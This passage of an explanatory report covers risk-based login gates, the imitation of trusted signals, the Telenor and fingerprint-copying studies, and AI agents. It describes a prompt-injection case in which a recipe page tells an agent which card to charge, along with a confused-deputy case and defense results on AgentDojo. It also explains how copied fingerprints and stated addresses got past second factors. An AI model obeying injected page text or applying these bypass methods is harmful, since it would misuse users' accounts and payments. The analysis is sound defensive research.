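# Imitated trust signals and the AI agents that rely on them

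## How a risk score decides whether to trust a request

When an online service receives a request to log in, pay, send a message or delete a file, it has to decide whether the person behind the request is entitled to make it. The usual evidence is a password, but many services also consider the network, device and browser the request came from, the time of day, and how fast the sender types. A *context signal* is a fact of this kind, other than a password or key, that a service uses to judge whether to trust a request. A *gate* is the rule, program or model that decides whether the requested action goes ahead. In login security, the use of gates that weigh context signals is called risk-based authentication, and large websites have used it for years.

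Attackers use *imitation*, or mimicry, which means making a hostile request carry the context signals of a trusted one so that the system checking it treats a stranger as a known user. The same problem now arises with *AI agents*, language models that can act through tools, for example by sending email, making payments or deleting files. An agent may also have to judge who is making a request, and it may rely on a name, a writing style or a claimed job. Researchers in login security, an older field, have expressed this judgement as a formula, which makes it easy to see where imitation can affect the result.

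### Why a correct password is not enough

Because people reuse passwords, attackers take names and passwords leaked from one site and automatically try them on others, a practice called credential stuffing. Other attackers use phishing, which means luring someone to a fake login page and recording what they type. A correct password therefore doesn't prove that the account's owner is logging in. In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) assume that any password can end up with an attacker. Their design always refuses a login with a wrong password and considers context signals only when the password is right.

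A service can offer everyone a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code sent to a phone, but most users decline when they have the choice. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook in 2021. If the service requires the second proof from everyone, many legitimate users cannot or will not complete it at every login. As a compromise, the service can score the context of each login and ask for the second proof only when the login looks odd.

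*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows services to monitor signals including network address, location, timing, browser data and typing rhythm to reduce risk. These measures are optional and do not replace proof of identity.

### From signals to a decision

Suppose someone enters the right password for an account. The service reads the IP address and derives the internet provider and country from it. It also reads the user agent string, a line of text the browser sends to identify its name, version and operating system. It may also take a *browser fingerprint*, the set of browser and device properties that a website can read and use to recognize a device. It then compares all this with a stored history of the account's logins.

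The comparison produces a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely the request is to be an attack. If the score is above a *threshold*, the gate asks for more proof or refuses the request. Freeman and colleagues use two thresholds. The gate lets the user in if the score is below the lower one, requires an *extra check* if it is between the two, and refuses if it is above the upper one. An extra check is further proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message or email. Each successful login then goes into the history, including an attacker's if the gate wrongly accepted it, so the next login from the same place looks more familiar.

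Choosing the threshold means trading one kind of error for another. If the threshold is very low, every login triggers the extra check, which makes the second proof compulsory. A very high threshold spares everyone the check but lets in every attacker with a stolen password.

Companies rarely publish which signals they use to judge a login, so *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2019) tested eight services from outside. The researchers opened accounts for 28 invented people and gave them weeks of ordinary-looking activity, mostly over the winter of 2017–2018. Then they logged in with one or more signals changed. Google, Amazon, LinkedIn, Facebook and the games shop GOG.com demanded extra checks in at least some cases, usually a verification code. Steam, Twitch and iCloud showed no clear reaction to any of the five signals tested. The network address carried the most weight.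 Amazon and GOG.com appeared to use only that signal of the five, while Google and LinkedIn combined it with details such as the browser and screen size. Services rarely refuse a login outright, because a real user they had misjudged would have no way back in.

These observations come from outside the services, and the gates may have changed in the years since. A service may well have used signals that nobody tested. The general design, which combines several signals into a score, matches the formula that Freeman and colleagues had published.

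### The formula

Freeman and colleagues developed their formula with login data from LinkedIn. In the simpler form that Wiefling and colleagues used in 2022, it reads:

$$S_u = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{p(x_k)}{p(x_k \mid u, \text{legit})}\right) \cdot \frac{p(u \mid \text{attack})}{p(u \mid \text{legit})}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $S_u$ is the risk score for a login to the account of user $u$.
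- $d$ is the number of signals, and $x_k$ is the value of signal number $k$ in this login, for instance a particular network or a particular browser version.
- $\prod$ is an instruction to multiply the fractions for all $d$ signals together.
- $p(x_k)$ is the share of all logins, across all users, that carry this value.
- $p(x_k \mid u, \text{legit})$ is the share of this user's own legitimate logins that carry it.
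- $p(u \mid \text{attack})$ is the probability that an attack, when one happens, is aimed at this user.
- $p(u \mid \text{legit})$ is the share of all legitimate logins that belong to this user.

Each signal contributes the frequency of its value among all users divided by that value's frequency in this user's history. A value that is rare overall but usual for this user gives a small fraction, which lowers the risk score, while a value that is common overall but new for this user raises it.

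The last fraction can be read as the user's chance of being attacked, relative to how often they log in. Without data on attacks, Wiefling and colleagues treat all users as equally likely targets. The fraction then reduces to the average number of logins per user divided by this user's number of logins. It equals 1 for someone who logs in as often as average and is below 1 for anyone who logs in more often.

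Why should the frequency among *everybody* stand on top? The underlying idea is a standard statistical test that divides the probability of seeing this login if it is an attack by the probability of seeing it if it is genuine. If both probabilities were known exactly, no other test would catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms. The user's history supplies an estimate for the genuine case. The attack case is harder, because a service has few recorded attacks on any one account. Freeman and colleagues get around this by assuming that an attacker's signals have nothing to do with whose account is under attack. With no further information about attackers, a randomly chosen user's signals can then serve as a stand-in for an attacker's. (Their full version also counts the reputation of each value, such as a network address known for abuse.)

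They call the assumption reasonable for indiscriminate attacks, in which someone works through a long list of accounts and cannot look up each victim's habits. They do not claim it holds for an attacker who picks a victim and copies that victim's signals.

If a user has never logged in from some network, that network's share of their history is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Freeman and colleagues fix this by smoothing, which reserves a little probability for values that have not appeared yet. After nine logins from nine different addresses, for example, one might allow for three unseen addresses and give each of the twelve a probability of 1/12. Their method also treats a new address from a familiar provider as less surprising than one from a new country. An early setting made a login from a new country only half as probable as one from the most common provider in the most common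 country. They judged that gap far too small and widened it. How much an unfamiliar value should raise the risk score is therefore partly the designer's choice.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a gate has two signals, network and browser, and a user's odds of being attacked are 1. The gate requires an extra check from anyone who scores above 0.1.

The owner's home network accounts for 2% of all logins and 90% of the owner's, so its factor is 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. The owner's browser accounts for 5% of all logins and 80% of the owner's, so its factor is 0.05/0.8, or about 0.063. Their product is about 0.0014. A stranger tries to log in with a network and a browser that the account has never used. If each is ten times as common among all users as in the owner's smoothed history, each contributes a factor of 10.

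| Who logs in | Network | Browser | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, as usual | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.0014 | enters |
| Stranger, nothing copied | 10 | 10 | 100 | extra check |
| Stranger, browser copied | 10 | 0.063 | 0.6 | extra check |
| Owner, traveling with the usual browser | 10 | 0.063 | 0.6 | extra check |
| Stranger, both copied | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.0014 | enters |

Copying one signal lowers a stranger's score most of the way from 100, but the gate still stops them. Copying both gives them exactly the owner's score. The owner on a trip gets the same score as a stranger with a copied browser. The gate can't distinguish the people in either pair because the score measures how closely a login resembles past ones, rather than who is logging in.

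If attackers always copied the victim's signals perfectly, those signals would be just as likely in an attack as in a genuine login. Their correct contribution to the score would then be 1, meaning no evidence either way, and the score in the example would also be 1, ten times the threshold. The formula returns 0.0014 because it still treats the attacker as a random stranger. So the better the imitation, the more the score understates the risk. Freeman and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can mimic the victim almost exactly gains nothing from knowing how the classifier works. Keeping the formula secret would not help against such an attacker.

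Scoring is still useful because most attackers do not copy everything. Wiefling and colleagues then measured how well the formula works against attackers of increasing skill.

### Forged, stolen, or true and misleading

A hostile request can come to carry a trusted signal in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Forging* works when the signal is only a statement by the sender. For example, a browser describes itself in the user agent string, and the service accepts that description without checking it. Freeman and colleagues class the string as very easy to mimic. A full browser fingerprint is harder to forge because many properties have to be consistent with one another, and the effort grows when an attacker targets many accounts.

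*Stealing* means copying a value that belongs to the victim. A fake login page can record the context signals along with the password. Freeman and colleagues call a signal phishable if an attacker can reproduce it after observing one accepted login, and they put network address, user agent string and browser fingerprint in that class. The time between logins is not phishable, since an attacker would have to observe several logins in a row. But it is a poor signal, because its values were much the same for users and attackers in a rough look at LinkedIn's data.

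The remaining way is to send a true signal that leads the service to a false conclusion. For example, when an attacker routes traffic through a machine in the victim's country, the service correctly identifies the machine's location but wrongly treats it as the person's location. An attacker who controls the victim's own computer through malware is an extreme case, because both the device and the network are genuine.

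A service can guard against forgery by checking the statement against something the sender does not control, and against theft by asking for evidence that doesn't work when copied. One example is a *bound credential*, which is proof of identity tied to a secret key, so copying what is visible does not reproduce it. The device proves that it holds the key by answering a new challenge each time, without sending the key. NIST accepts a device's identity as proof only when it is established in this kind of way. A browser cookie, the small file a site uses to recognize a returning browser, does not qualify, though it may keep an existing session going. A code that the user types in by hand as an extra check is not phishing-resistant under the NIST standard, because a fake site can pass it on to the real one.

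Neither remedy works when the signal is genuine but the conclusion drawn from it is false. Malicious software on the owner's computer may be able to use the owner's key without consent. The account holder may even be colluding with the attacker, and NIST concedes that "virtually nothing" in authentication can prevent that. The remaining option is to question whether this device or this location actually supports the gate's conclusion.

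### AI agents and where their gates stand

An AI agent repeatedly takes in the current state, reasons about what to do next, and makes a *tool call*, a structured request for another program to carry out an action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant whose user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, checks what is in the pantry and orders what is missing.

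The agent reads text from the user, websites, its tools and its own stored memory, and all of it enters the same model as input. This allows *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The potential harm is greatest for *consequential actions*, which are hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment or a deletion.

A developer can put a gate in front of the agent's tools, a separate program that checks each call and decides whether it may run, regardless of the model's output. This is more like the login gate, since it applies a fixed rule to defined inputs, and it could include limits based on risk. Siu and colleagues describe several versions, from written rules enforced while the agent runs to sandboxes that cut it off from sensitive systems. Someone has to write the rules, though, and a rule that checks only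 the agent's permissions can allow a call it should block. For example, an employee without access to salary data could ask an agent that has access to list everyone's pay, and the gate would let the call through. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

In other systems, the agent itself judges whether a request is legitimate and acts on that judgement, without a score from a separate program or a threshold set by an administrator. Much of the evidence is text that the sender may have written, such as a tone of voice, a stated job, or a *displayed identity*, which is an unverified name or label shown to the agent. A job title is easier to forge than a user agent string, because it takes only a few words rather than software.

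Such an agent would have to establish what Siu and colleagues call *source authorization*, which requires that every input that caused an action came from a source the system has authenticated. In the cooking example, the recipe page contains a line telling the agent which of the user's saved payment methods to charge. Paying for the groceries serves the user's task, but following that line is still a violation, however convincing it sounds, because only the user may choose the card and the instruction came from a website.

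Applied strictly, the rule would forbid too much. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to use the oven temperature on the page. Siu and colleagues therefore relax it in their combined definition of a secure action, which accepts an unauthenticated source if the action serves the user's task. But the definition already requires separately that every action serve the task, so the clause about sources can never rule anything out, and the card chosen by the website would pass. The strict version is worth keeping for consequential actions, such as choosing the card.

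Even the strict version depends on two things that an agent cannot get by reading a message more carefully: a list of authenticated sources and a way to trace which inputs caused an action. The list has to come from ordinary login machinery, so if a stranger has already passed a login gate by resembling the owner, the list includes the stranger. Siu and colleagues describe tracing the inputs as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Existing defenses approximate it, often crudely. On AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite for agents, marking off untrusted text with delimiters cut successful attacks by only about 28%. A detector for injected prompts cut them by 86%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 69% to 41.5%. An administrator who sets a login threshold too low similarly obstructs legitimate users.

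## A phone company's login data tested against four kinds of attacker

How often a login gate has to interrupt legitimate users depends on how much attackers can copy. In a 2022 study, Wiefling and colleagues measured the frequency of these interruptions by running the risk formula on records from Telenor, a Norwegian phone company whose customers use a single login for services such as cloud storage and billing. The records cover 3.3 million users, equal to about two thirds of Norway's population, and 31.3 million login attempts between February 2020 and February 2021. About 12.5 million attempts succeeded, and Telenor's security team had identified 87 of those as account takeovers.

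### The signals and their weights

The main tests used two signals, the user agent string and the IP address, each divided into weighted parts. The parts of the user agent string were the full text (0.53), the browser (0.27), the operating system (0.19) and the type of device (0.01). For the IP address, they were the full address (0.6), the internet provider (0.3) and the country (0.1), so an attacker who gets only the country right gains little.

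The researchers also tested a simpler gate, modeled on the open-source login product OpenAM, which counts the signals that exactly match an earlier login. This gate can produce only a few different scores, so small changes to the threshold have large effects. For attackers who knew the victim's country, one tiny adjustment cut the share blocked from 96% to 53%. The formula's finer scores avoided these jumps.

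### Four attackers who already have the password

All four attackers in the study hold the victim's correct password. They differ in what else they know.

- The *naive* attacker knows nothing else and logs in from anywhere in the world. Half of these simulated attacks used random addresses from 180 countries and random user agent strings. The other half used the most common ones, to represent someone who had bought servers or access to hijacked computers.
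- The *VPN* attacker knows the victim's country and connects through an address there, with a popular browser. (A VPN, or virtual private network, relays traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else.)
- The *targeted* attacker knows the victim's location, device and browser, and picks addresses and user agent strings that the victim would be likely to use.
- The *very targeted* attacker has gathered everything available about one victim, possibly including access to the victim's device or network through malware. For this case the researchers replayed the 87 real takeovers.

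The simulated targeted attacker was weaker than its description suggests. The researchers used the addresses and user agent strings that occurred most often in failed logins, instead of copying each victim's network and browser. The addresses were in Norway and appeared on a list of known attack sources. This attacker therefore had little advantage over the VPN attacker, and the results for the two are almost the same.

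The 87 takeovers are better evidence because real attackers carried them out. But a successful takeover doesn't show how much the attacker knew, so calling all of them "very targeted" is partly an assumption. The set also leaves out any takeovers Telenor's team didn't notice, and the closest imitations are probably the easiest to miss.

### The price of blocking more attackers

For each type of attacker, the researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the attacks scored above it. They then replayed the legitimate logins in order, scored each one against the history up to that point, and counted how often they would have triggered an extra check. An attack counts as blocked if it triggers the check, though the study did not test whether the attacker could then pass it.

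The table gives the number of extra checks that the median user would have faced over 12 logins.

| Share of attackers blocked | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 99.5% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Blocking 90% of targeted attackers requires checking the typical user once in 12 logins. Blocking 99% requires three checks in 12 logins, and blocking 99.9% requires eight. Out of 1,000 such attackers, the first increase stops 90 more and the second stops another nine.

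The real takeovers were much more expensive to catch.

| Takeovers caught, out of 87 | Takeovers missed | Extra checks in 12 logins |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 19 | 2 |
| 72 | 15 | 7 |
| 78 | 9 | 12 |
| 82 | 5 | 12 |

With a check every 6 logins, the gate catches 68 takeovers. Catching four more raises the typical user's burden from two checks to seven, and catching 78 means a check at every login. At that point the typical user might as well have a compulsory second proof of identity, which would have challenged all 87 attackers. The gate still lets nine of them in without a check, because their logins scored lower than the typical owner's own. (An attacker may get some help here from the victim's habits, since the formula gives lower scores to accounts with many logins.)

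A browser update, a new phone or a trip can raise an account owner's risk score. A naive attacker usually scores higher still, so a threshold can separate the two. When attackers copy more signals, their scores fall into the range that owners produce on unusual days, and an administrator who lowers the threshold to catch them also challenges those owners.

Information about past attacks helped against only one of the four attackers. When the researchers raised the risk for accounts with many failed logins, the gate became better at separating the 87 takeovers from genuine logins, at least when it aimed to catch fewer than 94% of the takeovers. It became worse against the other three attackers, who also targeted accounts with no record of earlier attacks. The researchers then added how often each address and browser appeared in failed logins, and the results worsened against all four attackers.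 Attackers tend to choose popular browsers, so this version penalized ordinary users for using one.

### Why infrequent users face more checks

A history of 12 logins is long for a Telenor user. The average user logged in 3.8 times during the year, and half logged in no more than twice. The researchers reported results at 12 to allow comparison with an earlier study. When users have a history of four logins, blocking 99% of targeted attackers requires checking the typical user at every second login, and catching at least 72 of the 87 takeovers requires a check at every login.

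People who log in less often also face more checks. When the system blocked 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, the average daily user faced a check every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. After a longer gap, the browser is more likely to have updated and the internet provider is more likely to have assigned a new address, so a genuine user looks less familiar. Infrequent users also build up a login history more slowly.

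Wiefling and colleagues expect most people to tolerate a check once a month, but they warn that someone surprised by one after several months may be unable to complete it. Giving Telenor's least frequent users the same experience as its daily users would mean blocking 97% of targeted attackers instead of 99.5%, which would let six times as many through.

Lowering the threshold as an account's history grows can recover part of this loss, because scores fall over time for owners and attackers alike. In one test, this blocked more than 99% of targeted attackers while checking the typical user on at most every second login. But the block rate ranged from about 86% to 99.5%, depending on which stretch of logins the researchers used to set the thresholds.

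The earlier study, *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), had found a much better trade-off. It ran the same formula on an e-learning site for medical students, with 780 users and 9,555 logins over 1.8 years. At 12 logins, blocking 99% of targeted attackers meant one check for the typical student, compared with three at Telenor. The 2022 study concludes that the two services behave similarly, and checks did become rarer at both as login histories grew. But a threefold difference in the number of checks matters to anyone choosing a threshold. The most likely explanation is that the students logged in more often. More than 80% of them did so daily or several times a week, while nearly half of Telenor's users logged in less than once a month.

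The comparison is rough because the two studies simulated the targeted attacker differently. In the student study, this attacker used the networks and browsers of other students, most of whom lived in the victim's city. That should have made the attacker harder to spot than the one in the Telenor study.

### Most of the attackers were weak imitators

About 97% of the attacks that the researchers identified at Telenor, or 2.2 million incidents, came from a country other than the victim's, while 58,000 came from the same country. A system that challenged every foreign login and no domestic one would therefore block 97% of the identified attacks, but it would not stop attackers who made their logins appear to come from Norway.

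Testing against weak attackers can also mislead an administrator about how much login history to store. Three months of stored logins worked about as well as a full year against naive attackers. But a gate set to block at least 99% of targeted attackers challenged even daily users at almost every login when it had less than six months of history.

The 97% figure may have been too high even in 2021. The researchers identified attack addresses by matching them against a public list, so they would have missed an attacker using a household connection that nobody had reported. Such connections are now easy to rent from residential proxy networks, which route customers' traffic through home devices, such as smart TVs and streaming boxes, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household.

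According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), one such network, NetNut, controlled at least two million devices. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) reports more than 550 groups using another network, IPIDEA, in seven days. Google acted against both networks in 2026 but found that operators who lose devices buy capacity from their competitors.

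These numbers count attackers, not login attempts, so they can't be used to update the 97% figure. They do show that many attackers can now get a home IP address in the victim's country without knowing much about the victim. That moves them from the naive category to the VPN category, where users face more checks for the same block rate.

### Newer tests report overall rates

The Telenor study is also limited to one country and one type of service, and its main tests used only two signals. A habit that looks suspicious in Norway may be normal elsewhere. In rural Myanmar, for example, people rely on staff in phone shops to set up their online accounts, and many accounts therefore start from the same connection. The researchers had to delete the original records for privacy reasons, but they published a synthetic version that other teams can use to test their own gates. It replaces the addresses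 and browsers while preserving the statistical relationships between them.

*A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication* (Sasikumar and Nagarajan, 2026) combines three machine-learning classifiers and reports 97.77% accuracy on a random sample of two million login attempts. Accuracy is a poor measure for events as rare as account takeovers. If the synthetic data contain takeovers in the same proportion as the original data, the sample would include only five or six, and a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.99% accurate.

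In their robustness tests, they added random noise to the data, blanked out some values and, to simulate an attack, multiplied values by random factors between 1.1 and 1.3. Accuracy fell to 93.87% in the simulated attack. These tests do not measure resistance to imitation, because an imitator makes a login *more* like the victim's, and random distortion can't be expected to do that.

Two other recent evaluations can neither confirm nor overturn the Telenor trade-off, because their figures average over attackers of every skill level. *Bridging the Gap Between Security and Convenience* (2025), a thesis based on more than 17 million events from a large login platform, reports that its best single model wrongly accepted 0.005% of illegitimate attempts and wrongly rejected 3.24% of legitimate ones. The model's strongest indicators of risk were location and network, which a residential proxy changes.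 *A Hybrid Multi-Model Framework for Personalized User-Level Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that, in a data set of 72 million records, its framework found 92% of all anomalies, and 96% of the logins it flagged were real anomalies.

An average block rate can mask large differences between types of attack. Wiefling and colleagues note that Doerfler and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's login gate blocked 99.99% of automated takeover attempts but only 92% of phishing attacks, so the share getting through was 800 times as large for phishing.

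The designer of a gate for an AI agent should ask for results broken down by type of attacker. For an agent that pays invoices by email, one test could use a stranger who knows only the owner's name, and another could use someone who also knows the owner's job and current projects. Harder tests could use an attacker who has read enough of the owner's messages to copy their style, and one who writes from the owner's own account. Each block rate should come with the number of genuine requests the gate interrupts to achieve it and the number of attacks tested, since a single takeover can change the Telenor rate by over a percentage point.

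## Copied browser fingerprints and skipped second factors

Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022), in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, copied the browser fingerprint of one laptop, presented it from another, and checked whether popular websites still asked for a *second factor*, a second proof of identity. The "targeted" attacker in the Telenor study, by contrast, did not copy any particular victim.

Many sites that offer a second factor ask for it only on devices they don't recognize. After one successful check, the site remembers the device and skips the second factor next time. An attacker whose device looks like the remembered one is never asked for the second factor, however strong it is. One shopping site in the study supported authenticator apps, and the copied fingerprint got around those too. This bypass removes a lot of protection, because a second factor tied to the owner's device stops more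 than 94% of hijacking attempts that start with phishing, according to a study of Google accounts that Lin and colleagues cite.

### What a fingerprint contains and who can read it

Part of a fingerprint is information that a browser gives to any page, including its name and version, the operating system, the preferred languages, the time zone, and the screen size. Pages need some of this for ordinary purposes, such as fitting text to the window. A page gets the rest by having the browser do small tasks. It can have the browser draw text and shapes, then read back the pixels, which differ slightly from one computer to another. It can also find out which fonts the computer has, or generate a short sound and read the resulting numbers.

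The combination of properties that a site can read from a browser is often distinctive. *Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) cites an early experiment by Peter Eckersley in which 83.6% of browsing sessions had a unique fingerprint, even though he collected far fewer properties than sites can read today.

But a distinctive fingerprint isn't necessarily secret. The code that collects it is ordinary JavaScript, the language that web pages run in a visitor's browser. It runs without a permission prompt and works as well on a fake login page as on the real one. A phishing page can steal a password only after the victim types it, but it can read the fingerprint as soon as the page loads. Cookies are better protected from fake pages, because a browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it.

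A site can make copying harder by choosing its own test image, so that a fingerprint made with a different image won't match. The protection is weak because the site has to send the drawing instructions to every visitor. Three tax sites in the study instead used the default settings of the same fingerprinting library, so one set of stolen values would have worked on all three. Lin and colleagues found only nine fixed images and two random ones among ten other popular banks.

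### Testing 300 sites

The researchers found login pages on 11,527 of the 20,000 most popular websites. About 93% of those login pages read basic browser properties, and 19% drew a test image. The researchers then chose 300 popular sites that ran fingerprinting code and offered a second factor, and tested them by hand with test accounts and their own personal accounts.

The researchers used one laptop as the owner's device and another, with a different browser and operating system, as the attacker's. They first confirmed that a site recognized the owner's laptop and challenged the other one. They then deleted all cookies and stored data from the owner's laptop. If the site still recognized it, the site was probably using the browser fingerprint. Finally, they logged in from the attacker's laptop with the correct password and a copy of the owner's fingerprint, and counted the copy as successful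 if no challenge appeared. They never completed a challenge on the attacker's laptop, so no site had a legitimate reason to trust it.

Only 16 of the 300 sites used fingerprints to remember devices, while the other 284 used cookies. Fingerprints were much more common among financial and tax services. Two of the four banks and four of the eight tax sites used them, compared with ten of the remaining 288 sites. All 300 sites had fingerprinting code, so finding it on a login page is weak evidence that the site uses fingerprints to recognize devices. Lin and colleagues suspect most of the code is for tracking.

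The copied fingerprint worked on ten of the 16 sites. Fourteen of the 16 normally required a second factor from a new device, and nine of those let the attacker's laptop in without one.

The remaining two sites were an ad-blocking service and a web infrastructure company. The ad-blocking service did not require a second factor by default. It emailed the owner about logins from new devices, but the copied fingerprint prevented that email. At the web infrastructure company, the researchers used stolen login cookies instead of a password. The copied browser details passed the site's check, but the site also checked the network address and refused access.

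Sites that collected more browser properties were not visibly harder to deceive. A ride-sharing service collected 379 properties and a tax site tested for 495 fonts, but the copied fingerprint deceived both. It worked on four of the six sites that used drawn images or other advanced techniques, and on six of the ten that relied on simpler properties.

### Why the network address made the difference

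The sites' treatment of the network address accounts for every result.

| How the site treated the network address | Sites | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Did not check it | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted any address in the owner's city | 2 | 2 |
| Checked it, but accepted an address stated by the client | 3 | 3 |
| Required an address that the owner had used before | 6 | 0 |

A rule that accepts the whole city is weak because an attacker can rent a connection there, and the residential proxy networks described earlier have made this easier since 2022. The three sites in the third row had a stricter rule, but they applied it to an address stated in the request itself. A request can state the address it originally came from, which is useful when the traffic has passed through a relay, but anyone can write that statement, and these sites accepted it from the researchers' laptop. A phishing page receives the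 victim's address when the victim visits, so the attacker knows which address to write.

Checking the owner's network address therefore stopped the attacker at six sites and failed at three, because the sites learned the address in different ways. A service can *observe* the address a browser connects from. It sends its replies to that address, so a sender who gave a false one would not receive them and could not finish logging in. An address written inside the request is *self-reported*, and the service relies on the sender to report it truthfully.

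Every part of a browser fingerprint collected by JavaScript is self-reported too, even the parts that look like measurements. The site's code runs on the visitor's computer, and the visitor controls what that computer sends back. If the site requests a drawing, it can't verify whether the pixels it receives are newly drawn or a saved copy.

A service could ask for a different drawing each time, which would make a saved copy useless. The one shopping site that the copy deceived put a random number into two of its seven images, but the researchers' saved images still worked, so the site evidently did not check the number. Lin and colleagues also discuss a published proposal in which each session produces a new random drawing that the site checks at the next login. They think this would stop their attack but remain open to others. A version that did not depend on earlier sessions would, in their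 view, need a protected area of the user's device that the user's own software cannot tamper with, which would make it close to a bound credential.

Checking the observed address does not stop an attacker who has taken over a computer in the victim's home, because that attacker will have the right address. The strict rule also burdens owners, who face a challenge whenever they travel or their provider assigns a new address. Lin and colleagues tested sites with their own accounts and did not measure how often ordinary customers would be challenged. This burden may be why some services don't apply the rule. One of the deceived tax sites recorded the address of every login and showed the list to the user, but did not use it to judge new logins.

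### What phishing pages were already collecting

The researchers checked whether criminals could already do this by examining about 327,000 phishing sites from three collections, dating from May 2018 to April 2021. They obtained a record of the running code for about 174,000. Of these, 87% read at least some fingerprint properties, and the share rose from 74% in the oldest collection to 91% in the newest.

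Those figures overstate the threat. Most of the pages read only basic properties, which a phishing page may do to recognize security scanners and hide from them. Between 5% and 7% of the sites in each collection used advanced techniques such as drawn images. Reading a value also doesn't mean sending it to the attacker. The researchers checked the records of 1,200 phishing sites by hand and found that 310 sent fingerprint values to a server. Another 418 sent scrambled data that might have included them.

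A more telling measure is how many pages collected everything needed to pass the check of the service they imitated. For one bank, which did not check addresses, the share rose from 1 of 83 pages in the oldest collection to 14 of 685 in the middle one and 74 of 330, or 22%, in the newest. For a credit card company, it fell from 61 of 89 in the oldest collection to none of 12 in the newest. Six pages imitating the ride-sharing service gathered the right kinds of data but used the wrong drawings or font tests, so the copied fingerprints would have failed.

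The researchers also compared this bank with another that required a familiar address. Phishing sites aimed at the first bank increased every year from 2016 to 2020, while those aimed at the second rose steeply and then fell sharply in 2020. Attackers may have been moving to the easier target, but Lin and colleagues can't establish the cause because they don't know when the second bank introduced its address check. By then, criminals could also buy fingerprints along with stolen passwords on underground markets.

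### What changed after disclosure

Lin and colleagues reported the problem to every vulnerable service, and six had replied by publication. The bank without an address check confirmed the attack and was working on a fix. One shopping site said it already knew about the problem.

The researchers retested the services at least 20 times between April and September 2021 and saw three of them change.

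- A trading service turned on the second factor by default for new accounts. It did not do so for existing ones, so older customers kept the weaker protection.
- A tax site stopped using fingerprints to remember devices and switched to cookies.
- The web infrastructure company removed its browser and address checks *before* the researchers contacted it. Stolen login cookies then worked from any device and any address.

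The first two changes may or may not have been responses to the disclosure. Eight of the vulnerable services also let users require a second factor at every login, which makes the copied fingerprint useless, but on all eight, users had to find the option and turn it on.

### The case for keeping fingerprint checks

Someone who has only a leaked password has no fingerprint to copy, so when they try to log in, the service detects an unfamiliar browser and asks for more proof. A survey of web tracking, *SoK* (2025), calls this a form of intrusion detection and adds that large services commonly combine fingerprints with other signals to counter credential stuffing and spam. Lin and colleagues agree that their attack doesn't help with guessed or leaked passwords. It also fails when the victim opens the phishing page on a device they don't normally use for the account.

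A fingerprint check can improve or weaken security, depending on what the service required before. A service that asked only for a password gains protection if it starts challenging unfamiliar browsers. But a service that already required a second factor at every login becomes easier to attack if it exempts familiar browsers, because a phishing page can collect everything an attacker needs to get the exemption.

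Fingerprints also change when the owner changes something. *CPU-Auth* (2026) reports that a widely used fingerprinting tool produced a different fingerprint after the researchers installed one new font. Individual properties are steadier. Lin and colleagues cite a large study in which at least 90% of them kept the same value for almost six months. A gate that compares properties one by one can therefore tolerate a new font, while one that requires an exact match of the whole fingerprint will challenge the owner.

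### How common the checks are now

No later study has produced a count comparable to the 16 in 300. The closest is *Simple But Not Secure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which found 910 sites with a second factor among the 10,000 most popular and examined 407 of them closely. Of those, 180 offered to remember a device, and 93 of the 180 relied on cookies alone. The other 87 used fingerprints, network addresses or some mixture. The paper does not count fingerprints separately, so at most 48% of the 180 sites could have used them.

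Lin and colleagues deleted a laptop's cookies and checked whether the site still recognized it. A site that required both a cookie and a matching fingerprint would not have recognized the laptop, so they would have counted that site among the cookie users. The figures of 5% and 48% therefore don't show a rise.

Cookies had problems too. Three of the 93 sites issued cookies that an attacker could forge or reuse, and one of these accepted the attacker's own cookie on the victim's account. Malicious browser extensions can read cookies, and 74 of the sites kept trusting a device for 30 days or longer. Wang and colleagues recommend combining cookies with fingerprints, addresses and behavior, much as Lin and colleagues do. This helps because an ordinary phishing page can copy a fingerprint but can't read the cookie, though malware on the victim's computer can take both.

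In the summer of 2024, Annamalai and colleagues had 30 people browse 3,000 leading sites and found fingerprinting code, whatever its purpose, on 471 of them, about 16%. An automated crawler that visited the same pages missed 211 of the 471. At 15 of these, the code ran only on login, account or sign-up pages.

Even the choice of crawler affects such figures. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), an ordinary Chromium browser recorded fingerprinting on a share of pages 7 to 8 percentage points higher than two other crawlers did. When the researchers left one graphics technique out of the definition, Chromium's share was about 3 points lower than the others'. A change of a few points between studies from different years therefore can't establish a trend.

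Outsiders have an even harder time seeing how websites use fingerprints in login decisions. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter examined logins and password resets at 50 major websites in late 2024 but excluded risk scoring, because sites often conceal whether and how they use it.

### Looking for contradictions in a copy

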